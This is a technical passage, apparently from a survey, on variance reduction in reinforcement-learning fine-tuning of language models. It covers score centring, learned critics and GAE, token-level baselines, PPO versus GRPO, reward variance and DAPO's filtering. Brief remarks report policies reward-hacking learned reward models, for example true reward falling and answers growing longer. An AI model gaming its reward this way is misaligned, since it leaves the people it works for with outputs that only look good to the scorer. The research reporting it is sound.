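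Suppose the policy in training gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler, the program that generates the responses, produces B 60% of the time. The score function is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. If every response gets a reward of 1, the rewards give no reason to prefer either response, yet the average update is 0.6·0.5 − 0.4·0.5 = 0.1, which makes B more probable. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift. It brings the policy's probabilities closer to the sampler's. When the sampler receives the new parameters, its probabilities change too, and the error can build up over many steps.

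Weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities removes the drift, but rare tokens can have huge ratios. Most training code therefore caps the ratios, which brings back some of the drift. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the score function's average under the sampler. In the example this average is 0.1, so the centred scores are 0.4 for B and −0.6 for A, and the average update is 0.6·0.4 − 0.4·0.6 = 0. For a language model, the code averages over the possible next tokens at each position. Averaging over only the 128 most probable tokens gave results as good as using the full vocabulary and added less than 1% to training time.

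Han and Hu work out when score centring is still useful after subtracting the group mean. If the code uses one probability ratio for the whole response, it is redundant. Let s_i be the weighted score function of response i, and c its average under the sampler. Then

Σ (R_i − M)·(s_i − c) = Σ (R_i − M)·s_i

because the advantages add up to zero, so c has no effect. With a separate ratio for each token, the average score depends on the text so far and differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel. Han and Hu therefore recommend score centring for token-level ratios with a cap. It also works with a single response per prompt, where there is no group mean to subtract.

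Score centring corrects a bias and isn't meant to reduce variance. It does nothing when the sampling and training programs agree. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths while storing the sampler's numbers at lower and lower precision. With mild compression, uncorrected policy gradients reached 58% training accuracy. With the most severe compression, score centring reached 30%, capped ratios reached 12% and every other method stayed below 5%. They made the mismatch unusually large to get clear results from short runs, so the benefit in ordinary training is uncertain.

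Centring is not enough when the policy moves far from the sampler, because the rewards still come from continuations that the sampler generated. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Score Centering* that centring could fail when the sampler was rarely updated and on tasks where a model acts over many steps, such as games and online shopping. They added a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampler. Centring with this penalty and capped ratios gave the best final results on all six of their multi-step tasks, including a 14.3% improvement over score centring alone on AppWorld, a test of using apps.

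Marek and Ryabinin point out that a baseline equal to the expected reward at each point in the text would also remove the drift on average. The group mean can't do this because it is the same for every token in a response, while the expected reward rises after a promising start and falls after a mistake.

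## Baselines predicted by a trained network

Unlike the group mean, the baseline from a critic can change within a response. From the prompt and the tokens so far, the critic predicts the expected final reward:

V(x, y_<t) ≈ E[r(x,y) | x, y_<t]

Before the first token, this is the expected reward for the prompt, which the group mean also estimates.

The critic is usually a copy of the policy with a new output layer that gives one number at every token. In the simplest training scheme, the target at each token is the reward that the finished response received. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens therefore provides 1,000 examples with a target of 1. (This leaves out the KL penalty. If the code puts it in the reward, the critic also predicts the penalties still to come.)

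Subtracting the network's prediction, V, from the final reward does not change the average gradient, even if the prediction is poor, but a poor prediction can make the gradient noisier.

### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually computes advantages from the critic's predictions using generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Suppose the policy writes four tokens and the checker returns a reward of 1. Before each token, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Let δ_t be the change in the prediction when the policy adds token t. For the last token, δ_t is the actual reward minus the last prediction. The four values of δ_t are 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The critic's predictions imply that the second token was a mistake and that the third corrected it.

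GAE adds the changes from each token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at every step:

A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. At λ = 0, the advantage is only the immediate change in the prediction.

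If the critic is right, a response with this second token succeeds 30% of the time. At λ = 1, the token's advantage is 0.4 in 30% of samples and −0.6 in the rest, which averages −0.3 with a variance of 0.21. At λ = 0, the advantage is always −0.3 because it doesn't depend on what the policy writes afterwards.

Suppose the critic is wrong, and the true success rate after the second token is 70%. At λ = 1 the advantage averages 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is correct. At λ = 0 it is still −0.3, so training makes a good token less likely, and collecting more samples doesn't fix this. Values of λ in between mix the two problems.

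The right λ depends on the length of the response. With λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 in the first token's advantage, and the critic's predictions determine almost all of it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use a rule from earlier work that adapts λ to the number of tokens L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

For long responses, the final reward's weight at the first token is about e^(−1/α) regardless of length, or 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5.

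### Why many pipelines dropped the critic

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states that a critic as large as the policy roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls a per-token critic computationally prohibitive and numerically unstable for long reasoning with sparse rewards. Several groups trained such critics in 2026, so "prohibitive" is too strong, but the added memory and computation are substantial.

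The critic's prediction task is also hard. Its target is the outcome of a single continuation, so a half-finished solution that would succeed 60% of the time has a target of 1 in some samples and 0 in others. Predicting the average requires estimating how likely unfinished reasoning is to succeed, which can be nearly as difficult as solving the problem.

Errors in these predictions mislead the policy whenever λ is below 1. Ahmadian and colleagues found the highest reward at λ = 1, where the critic can't bias the gradient. But Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that in several comparisons, every value tried below 1 was low enough to drown out the final reward. The report on DeepSeek-R1, the model that popularised training without a critic, compared only 0.95 and 1. On reasoning tasks of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which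 leaves the final reward about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. This gave clearly higher training rewards than λ = 1. Some of the evidence against critics may therefore reflect a badly chosen λ.

### The case for token-level baselines

Researchers returned to critics because responses got longer. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a solution succeeds because of one good step, GRPO reinforces its filler and mistakes as strongly as that step. These errors average out over many samples, but a longer response has more tokens that add noise to the estimate.

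Mishra and colleagues also say that the group mean is increasingly biased in tasks with many turns and a reward at each. The advantage at a given step is biased, since it includes rewards the policy has already received, but the average gradient is not. Past rewards and a baseline fixed by the prompt both average to zero when multiplied by the score function of a later token, so the practical problem is again noise.

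Groups also slow down training, because it has to wait for the slowest response in each group. With a critic, one response per prompt is enough.

### Making the critic reliable

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for the causes of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach almost 100% on these, but PPO with a critic collapsed. Training became stable at λ = 1 when they limited the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. At λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors enter the advantages, training was unstable again.

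Two changes to the critic fixed most of this. The usual output layer can predict any number, including values below 0 or above 1 that are impossible for an average of 0/1 rewards. Squeezing the predictions into the possible range let the policy approach a perfect training score. (Bounding the reward itself also steadied critics in the RLHF experiments of Fu and colleagues.)

The second change was to train the critic on the final reward. Many implementations instead use a λ-weighted target that contains the critic's own earlier predictions. With that target, the critic looked almost perfect by the usual measure of fit because it was mostly predicting its own earlier predictions, but the policy was still unstable. Training the critic on the final reward was more stable, even with λ = 0.99 for the policy.

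Qi and colleagues then compared their recipe with Dr. GRPO on about 40,300 maths problems. Their method sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses. The critic did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another maths dataset, it did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about as well with another. When a language model scored open-ended answers against a rubric, which is closer to RLHF, the critic learned faster but the group mean eventually caught up. Qi and colleagues didn't measure gradient variance, and matching the number of responses doesn't account for the compute used to train the critic.

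A new critic also needs some training before its predictions are useful, so pipelines often pretrain it on the starting policy's responses before the policy begins to change. Qi and colleagues pretrained the critic for 15 iterations in their larger runs, but saw no benefit on the small problem set. Venkatraman and colleagues used 20 steps and suspect that much longer pretraining, on responses from several policies, would help the critic keep up as the policy changes.

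### Privileged information for the critic

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy can't. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function. The extra information must be independent of the token being evaluated, given the text before it. It can include a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt with their rewards, but not the reward of the response being evaluated.

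A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with each of three baselines: the group mean, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, the privileged critic received the correct answer. On tasks that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, it received the other three responses in the group and their rewards. On Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn, it received the completed grid.

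The privileged critic reached the highest training reward on every task. The ordinary critic beat the group mean on the puzzles, fell slightly behind it on the programs and did much worse on Sudoku. A baseline that changes from token to token can therefore do worse than a single number. On Sudoku, the ordinary critic has to predict whether a partly filled grid can still be completed, while the privileged one only has to compare the grid with the solution.

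Venkatraman and colleagues measured how much of the rewards' variance each critic explained, not the variance of the gradient. If a critic explains 40%, the advantages have 60% of the rewards' variance. The privileged critic explained more on every task, with the largest gain on Sudoku, where the reward also improved most. Since λ was 1, the extra information could help only by reducing noise, so this is good evidence that better baselines speed up learning. But the results cover only training rewards for small models, and the runs with critics used 1.5 to 2 times as many GPUs as those with the group mean.

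The groups had only four or eight responses. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that larger groups probably wouldn't have closed the gap, but they did not test this. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, going from eight responses to 16 lowers the standard error of the leave-one-out mean from 0.19 to 0.13, but it also halves the number of different prompts in a batch of the same size. Even a perfect estimate of the prompt's expected reward would not account for the tokens generated after the prompt. Averaging the gradient over more responses reduces noise, but it also does so when a critic is used.

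Wei and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that for batches of 4,096 responses, groups of 16 were at or near the best size for GRPO, judged by how closely the direction of the estimated gradient matched that of the true gradient.

For cases where the critic may be unreliable, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a mixture called Tether:

b = (1 − ρ) · (mean of the other responses) + ρ · V

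The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the code adjusts it to the value that would have best predicted the rewards. With a leave-one-out mean of 0.5, a critic's prediction of 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, the baseline is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.62. Tether beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, including formal theorem proving. It beat the group mean on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku. ρ ended higher on Sudoku than on any other task, so the critic had become useful by the end of training. The ordinary critic's poor result probably came from inaccurate predictions early in training.

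### Learned advantages without bias

Pan and colleagues avoid the bias of GAE by using the critic's predicted advantages as a control variate. They measured variance from actual gradients at the first training step, which is the most direct measurement in the 2026 work on critics. The critic's baseline alone reduced variance by about 30%.

The critic had 8 billion parameters and was pretrained at length on 8.2 million solutions. Five Qwen3 models had each written 16 solutions to each of about 103,000 maths problems. Pan and colleagues then trained policies of three sizes for 100 updates, with 8,192 responses in each. Dr. GRPO took about 6,000 smaller updates. The table gives Dr. GRPO's average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem, followed by that of Pan and colleagues' method.

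| Policy size | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.4 / 53.2 | 25.9 / 29.3 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 67.1 / 68.8 | 39.5 / 40.7 | 3.5 / 4.8 | 3.5 / 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 80.3 / 78.5 | 59.1 / 59.1 | 10.6 / 13.1 | 10.7 / 10.9 |

The two methods are about equal overall. The new method needed 0.8 million responses during reinforcement learning, compared with 1.6 million for Dr. GRPO, but its pretraining used 8.2 million, far more than it saved. The new method makes sense mainly for a developer who already has the old responses or can reuse the critic.

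Lower variance produced better models than plain REINFORCE, but it is less clear how much the predicted advantages contributed. The predicted advantages didn't lower the variance for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, yet it still scored 68.8% on MATH500, compared with 62.3% for REINFORCE. Pan and colleagues report no training run that used the critic as an ordinary baseline, and such a run might have done as well.

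One experiment replaced the reward with the predicted advantages in the policy's update. This version learned faster at first, so the critic's predictions were informative. It then slowed down while the unbiased version kept improving.

### A token baseline without a critic

The Optimal Token Baseline of Li and colleagues changes along the response but needs no second network. At token position t, it is a weighted average of the rewards in the group:

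B_t = Σ R_i·W_i,t / Σ W_i,t

The weight W_i,t estimates the sum of the squared lengths of the score functions for the first t tokens of response i. Each token contributes 1 − 2p + Σ p_v², where p is the probability of the chosen token and the sum covers the probability p_v of every token v in the vocabulary. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, choosing the likely one adds 0.02 and choosing the unlikely one adds 1.62. The policy has already computed these probabilities, so the weights take almost no extra computation.

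If a group has one correct and one wrong response, with weights of 2 and 6 at token 100, the baseline at that token is 0.25. If the weights are 12 and 8 by token 600, the baseline has risen to 0.6, and the correct response's advantage has fallen from 0.75 to 0.4. Both responses have the same baseline at each position, so it can't fall only for the response that has just made a mistake, as a critic's prediction can.

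The average includes the response's own reward, and Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible. The bias is harder to ignore at the end of the longest response, where no other response is left to average with, so the formula gives an advantage of zero.

Their experiments compare a token-level baseline with a response-level baseline that uses the same kind of weights, added up over the whole response. In each cell, the first number is for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without tools, and the second is for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could run Python.

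| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 / 18.5 | 31.4 / 27.6 | 80.9 / 59.5 | 90.5 / 76.9 |
| Weighted, one per response | 30.1 / 21.2 | 33.1 / 30.6 | 80.6 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 75.7 |
| Weighted, one per token position | 30.3 / 28.1 | 37.3 / 41.5 | 85.1 / 79.5 | 93.4 / 84.7 |

The token-level version did best on every test, by a wide margin when the model could use Python. It also performed about as well with four responses per prompt as with 32, and using four cut the number of generated tokens by about two-thirds. These scores are the highest each run reached, so they don't reflect what happened later with the other baselines, when the size of the gradient eventually surged and performance collapsed.

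Li and colleagues estimated gradient variance with the same approximation they used to set their weights, so the reduction they report is not independent evidence. The steady gradients and better scores are stronger evidence. They also found that longer responses within a group could have smaller score functions, which is evidence against OPO's assumption that longer responses have larger ones.

### PPO against group methods

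Most of the earlier comparisons that Wei and colleagues cite favoured PPO on long tasks. *Learning without critics?* (2025) found this in simulated control, and *Turn-PPO* (2026) found it with language-model agents. But many comparisons used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently.

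With a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used four or 16 responses. At 1,024 and 4,096 responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, with up to 64 turns per task. On these tasks, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

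Wei and colleagues explain this by the direction of the gradient. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, which is 1 if they point the same way. Let ν be the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.98 for GRPO. A larger batch reduces noise but not the critic's bias, so GRPO has the higher expected cosine above about 433 responses. Raising λ moves PPO's c closer to 1, which either increases the batch size GRPO needs to exceed PPO or prevents GRPO from exceeding it at all.

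Measurements on a simulated running robot fit this account. PPO's average gradient was always less accurate than GRPO's, but its noise was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's ν rose from 144 on five-action tasks to 4,032 on 200-action tasks, which may explain why longer tasks need larger batches before GRPO catches up with PPO. Wei and colleagues did not measure either quantity in language models.

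Counting the critic's computation changes the comparison again. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computation. These figures somewhat favour PPO, because its critics were pretrained and could see the grading tests. Each terminal result comes from a single training run.

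## How the spread of rewards limits learning

The variance of the reward measures how much the rewards for the policy's responses to one prompt differ. If the rewards are all the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This variance is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which is noise that a good baseline reduces.

In the two-response example with rewards of 0 and 1, the reward variance and the true gradient are both p(1−p), where p is the probability of the better response, B. At p = 0.5, both reach their maximum of 0.25, while the gradient estimate has zero variance if the baseline is the expected reward. At p = 0.001, both are only about 0.001, although the policy almost always gives the worse response.

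If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the policy's responses earn nearly the same reward. For rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇E[r(x,y)]‖ ≤ 6 · L · κ · SD^(2/3)

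Here SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses to the prompt, L is the number of tokens in a response, and κ is the most a small change in the parameters can move the logits at any position, relative to the size of the change. If SD shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient shrinks by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient vanishes when all the responses get the same reward, even if that reward is low.

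A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. With the expected reward as the baseline, the gradient is the average of the advantage times the score function s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖∇E[r(x,y)]‖ ≤ SD · √E[‖s‖²]

The softmax function keeps each token's score function no longer than √2·κ, so a long score function can't make up for tiny advantages.

Both bounds are upper limits, so a large spread of rewards does not guarantee a large gradient. For example, a reward decided by a coin toss has a standard deviation of 0.5, but its expected gradient is zero because no response is better than any other.

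Supervised training does not have this problem. In the two-response example, training on B as the correct answer follows the gradient of log p. This gradient is 1−p, which equals 0.999 when p = 0.001. With exact gradients and very small steps, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 8 units of training time (learning rate times number of steps) with supervised training and about 1,013 with reinforcement learning. For simple linear models, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/SD², while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/SD).

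They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. The model often continued the prompt's text instead of doing the task, so all its responses were about equally poor. PPO changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards and the change in its average reward was 0.48 with PPO and 0.05 with supervised training.

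Razin and colleagues tested whether the cause was that PPO never sampled a good response. They used small classification tasks, where code can compute the exact gradient from the rewards of all possible labels. They first trained each model to divide its probability among several labels for each example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

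A higher learning rate didn't help, since it enlarges the updates from every prompt and leaves the low-spread prompts with the same small share of the total. The Adam optimiser has the same limitation because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus also failed, but a short supervised stage before PPO worked. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1% of the examples, for 40% of the usual steps, let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised stage. None of these experiments used a reward learned from human feedback.

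### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the score differences. Suppose a policy's likely responses to a prompt deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is 900 times smaller than that of the deserved rewards. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't prevent this shrinkage, because a model may use the rest of its range for responses that the policy almost never writes.

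Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. In the proof, training with the inaccurate model is faster because it scores one good response far above all the others.

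Their main experiment used ArmoRM, an open reward model, in place of human judgment so that they could measure the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts, varying the share of prompts for which the policy had written both responses. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but shrank the differences between their scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale, then used each one to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO.

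| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
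| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. It correlated more strongly with the average of variance and overall accuracy, at 0.94, than with either alone. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow to learn from, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

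Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. More accurate reward models tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, because different policies write different responses, and a reward model may assign widely spread rewards to one policy's responses but similar rewards to another's. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families and found that the best one varied by policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise accordingly.

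Accuracy is a better guide when a system samples several answers and shows the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted results in this use. In RLHF, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always produce a better policy, but the paper put more emphasis on reward hacking. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

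Some errors in a reward model can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can get stuck on mediocre responses. In the paper's simplest setting, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a mediocre response has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, the best response has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The expected reward is 0.16, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.3·0.34 ≈ 0.10 and the best one's at 0.01·0.84 ≈ 0.008. Once most samples are the mediocre response, they get the same reward and learning stalls. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response 0, only the best response's logit would grow.

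Giving partial credit for partly correct answers can therefore slow training if the policy writes them much more often than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues also adjusted the accuracy measure to weight errors by how much they harm training. The adjusted measure usually predicted RLHF results better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

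With 0/1 rewards and a small group, all the sampled responses can get the same reward even if the policy sometimes solves the problem. If the success rate is p, the probability of such a unanimous group is

p^G + (1−p)^G

If each response succeeds with probability p, all eight responses in a group receive the same reward 0.8% of the time at p = 0.5 and 66% of the time at p = 0.05. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, so at p = 0.05 about two-thirds of the sampling is wasted. The gradient estimate is still right on average because the groups with mixed rewards make up for the others.

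Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with the group mean as the baseline, the update from a group with k correct responses is

k(G−k)/G² · (average score function of the correct responses − average score function of the wrong ones)

The factor k(G−k)/G² is the variance of the group's rewards. It is 0.25 if four of eight responses are correct and 0.11 if only one is.

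Bay and Yearick applied the formula for unanimous groups to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, compared with 59% of groups of four and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figure, 43%. These figures are for one fixed model, and the share changes as a policy learns.

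They also say that 11.2% of the problems would give unanimous groups at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. This claim is too strong, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64, and a larger group could still include a correct answer.

### DAPO's filter and its cost

As a policy solves more of its training problems, more groups become unanimous and fewer prompts in each batch contribute to learning. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *DAPO* with dynamic sampling, which discards every unanimous group and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths, adding several changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, the last change, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

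Unanimous groups have no effect on the policy even without a filter, so training already favours problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to the filter, but discarding unanimous groups doesn't change the average direction of the gradient if all the remaining groups have equal weight and the loss has no KL term. Refilling the batch makes the gradient larger and less noisy, much like using a bigger batch and a higher learning rate. *Reinforce-Ada* instead adapts the number of responses to each prompt, which helps with hard problems because it makes a mixed group more likely.

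If 44% of groups are unanimous, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many responses, and this number grows as the policy masters more problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, the filter needed 3.5 times as many samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that published step counts don't show this extra sampling, because they count updates, and one update can take several rounds of sampling.

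*DAPO* reports that the extra sampling hardly changed total training time, because the longest responses already took up most of the generation time and the run needed fewer updates. This result depends on having hardware that would otherwise be idle while the longest responses finish. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid the extra sampling by first predicting each prompt's difficulty, then generating responses only for prompts of intermediate difficulty.

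Other tests found smaller benefits from dynamic sampling. In *Knapsack RL* (2025), it raised GRPO's overall benchmark score from 45.2 to 46.2. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no gain in accuracy with groups of eight, even though the training objective was higher. The paper explains that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the worse ones, but DAPO's rule discards only whole groups.

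### Low reward variance in multi-step agents

A group whose responses all get the same reward can still change the policy if the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because neither depends on the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

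Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that low reward variance can damage the reasoning of agents, models that act over several turns. When they sorted prompts by reward variance, the part of the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. Training on low-variance prompts therefore mostly follows these two terms, which have nothing to do with the task. They link this to "template collapse", in which the agent's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the problem. Entropy doesn't reveal the collapse, so they check how easily the model's own probabilities can match a piece of reasoning to its prompt.

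In a test of whether reward variance affects learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Its success rate was 21.1% when trained on the quarter with the highest reward variance and 11.0% when trained on the quarter with the lowest.

Their remedy ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. Unlike DAPO, it doesn't sample replacements, so it saves computation. In one set of Sokoban runs, each step took 26% to 41% less time. The table gives the highest success rate in each run, first without the filter and then with it. In FrozenLake the agent crosses slippery ice, and in Countdown it combines numbers to reach a target.

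| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA (maths) | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 / 28.9 | 67.0 / 77.9 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 97.9 / 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 / 21.3 | 66.8 / 68.9 | 90.8 / 93.6 | 95.7 / 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 / 21.1 | 70.9 / 67.9 | 91.2 / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 / 11.7 | 23.2 / 23.8 | 91.2 / 92.6 | 96.5 / 97.9 |

The gains on Sokoban are large for three of the four algorithms, but many of the other differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The same unfiltered training setup on Sokoban, with eight prompts and 16 attempts at each, scored 12.9% in one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons and 15.6% in another.

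In FrozenLake, the ice can make the agent slip at random, so two equally good attempts can get different rewards. Reward variance then partly reflects luck, which makes it a less reliable guide for filtering. When Wang and colleagues increased the randomness, the filter helped at levels up to 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. Filtering also does little good when all prompts have similar reward variance, because it discards useful data more or less at random.

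### Why multiplying the rewards is not enough

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, but it doesn't make the gradient easier to estimate, because the noise in the estimate grows by the same factor as the gradient. In the two-response example with p = 0.01 and the expected reward as the baseline, the gradient is 0.0099 and the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate is 0.097. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises these to 0.099 and 0.97. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes about 97 samples in both cases.

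Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves each prompt's share of the gradient unchanged, and a group of responses with identical rewards still gives no update. With a KL penalty, the multiplication has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by 10. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards did not change the pattern of their results.

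Suggested remedies for a low spread of rewards include sampling more responses per prompt and training the reward model to leave a larger margin between preferred and rejected responses. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the scores for each prompt so that their variance rises while their average and ranking stay the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also gives more weight to prompts with little spread. Enlarging small differences helps only if the reward model has ranked those responses correctly, since it enlarges the reward model's errors too.

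## Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. Its advantage for response i is

A_i = (R_i − M)/σ, with σ = √[(1/G) · Σ (R_j − M)²]

where M is the mean of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training code adds a tiny constant to σ so that it never divides by zero. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight with 0/1 rewards.

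| Correct answers | σ | Undivided: correct / wrong | Divided: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
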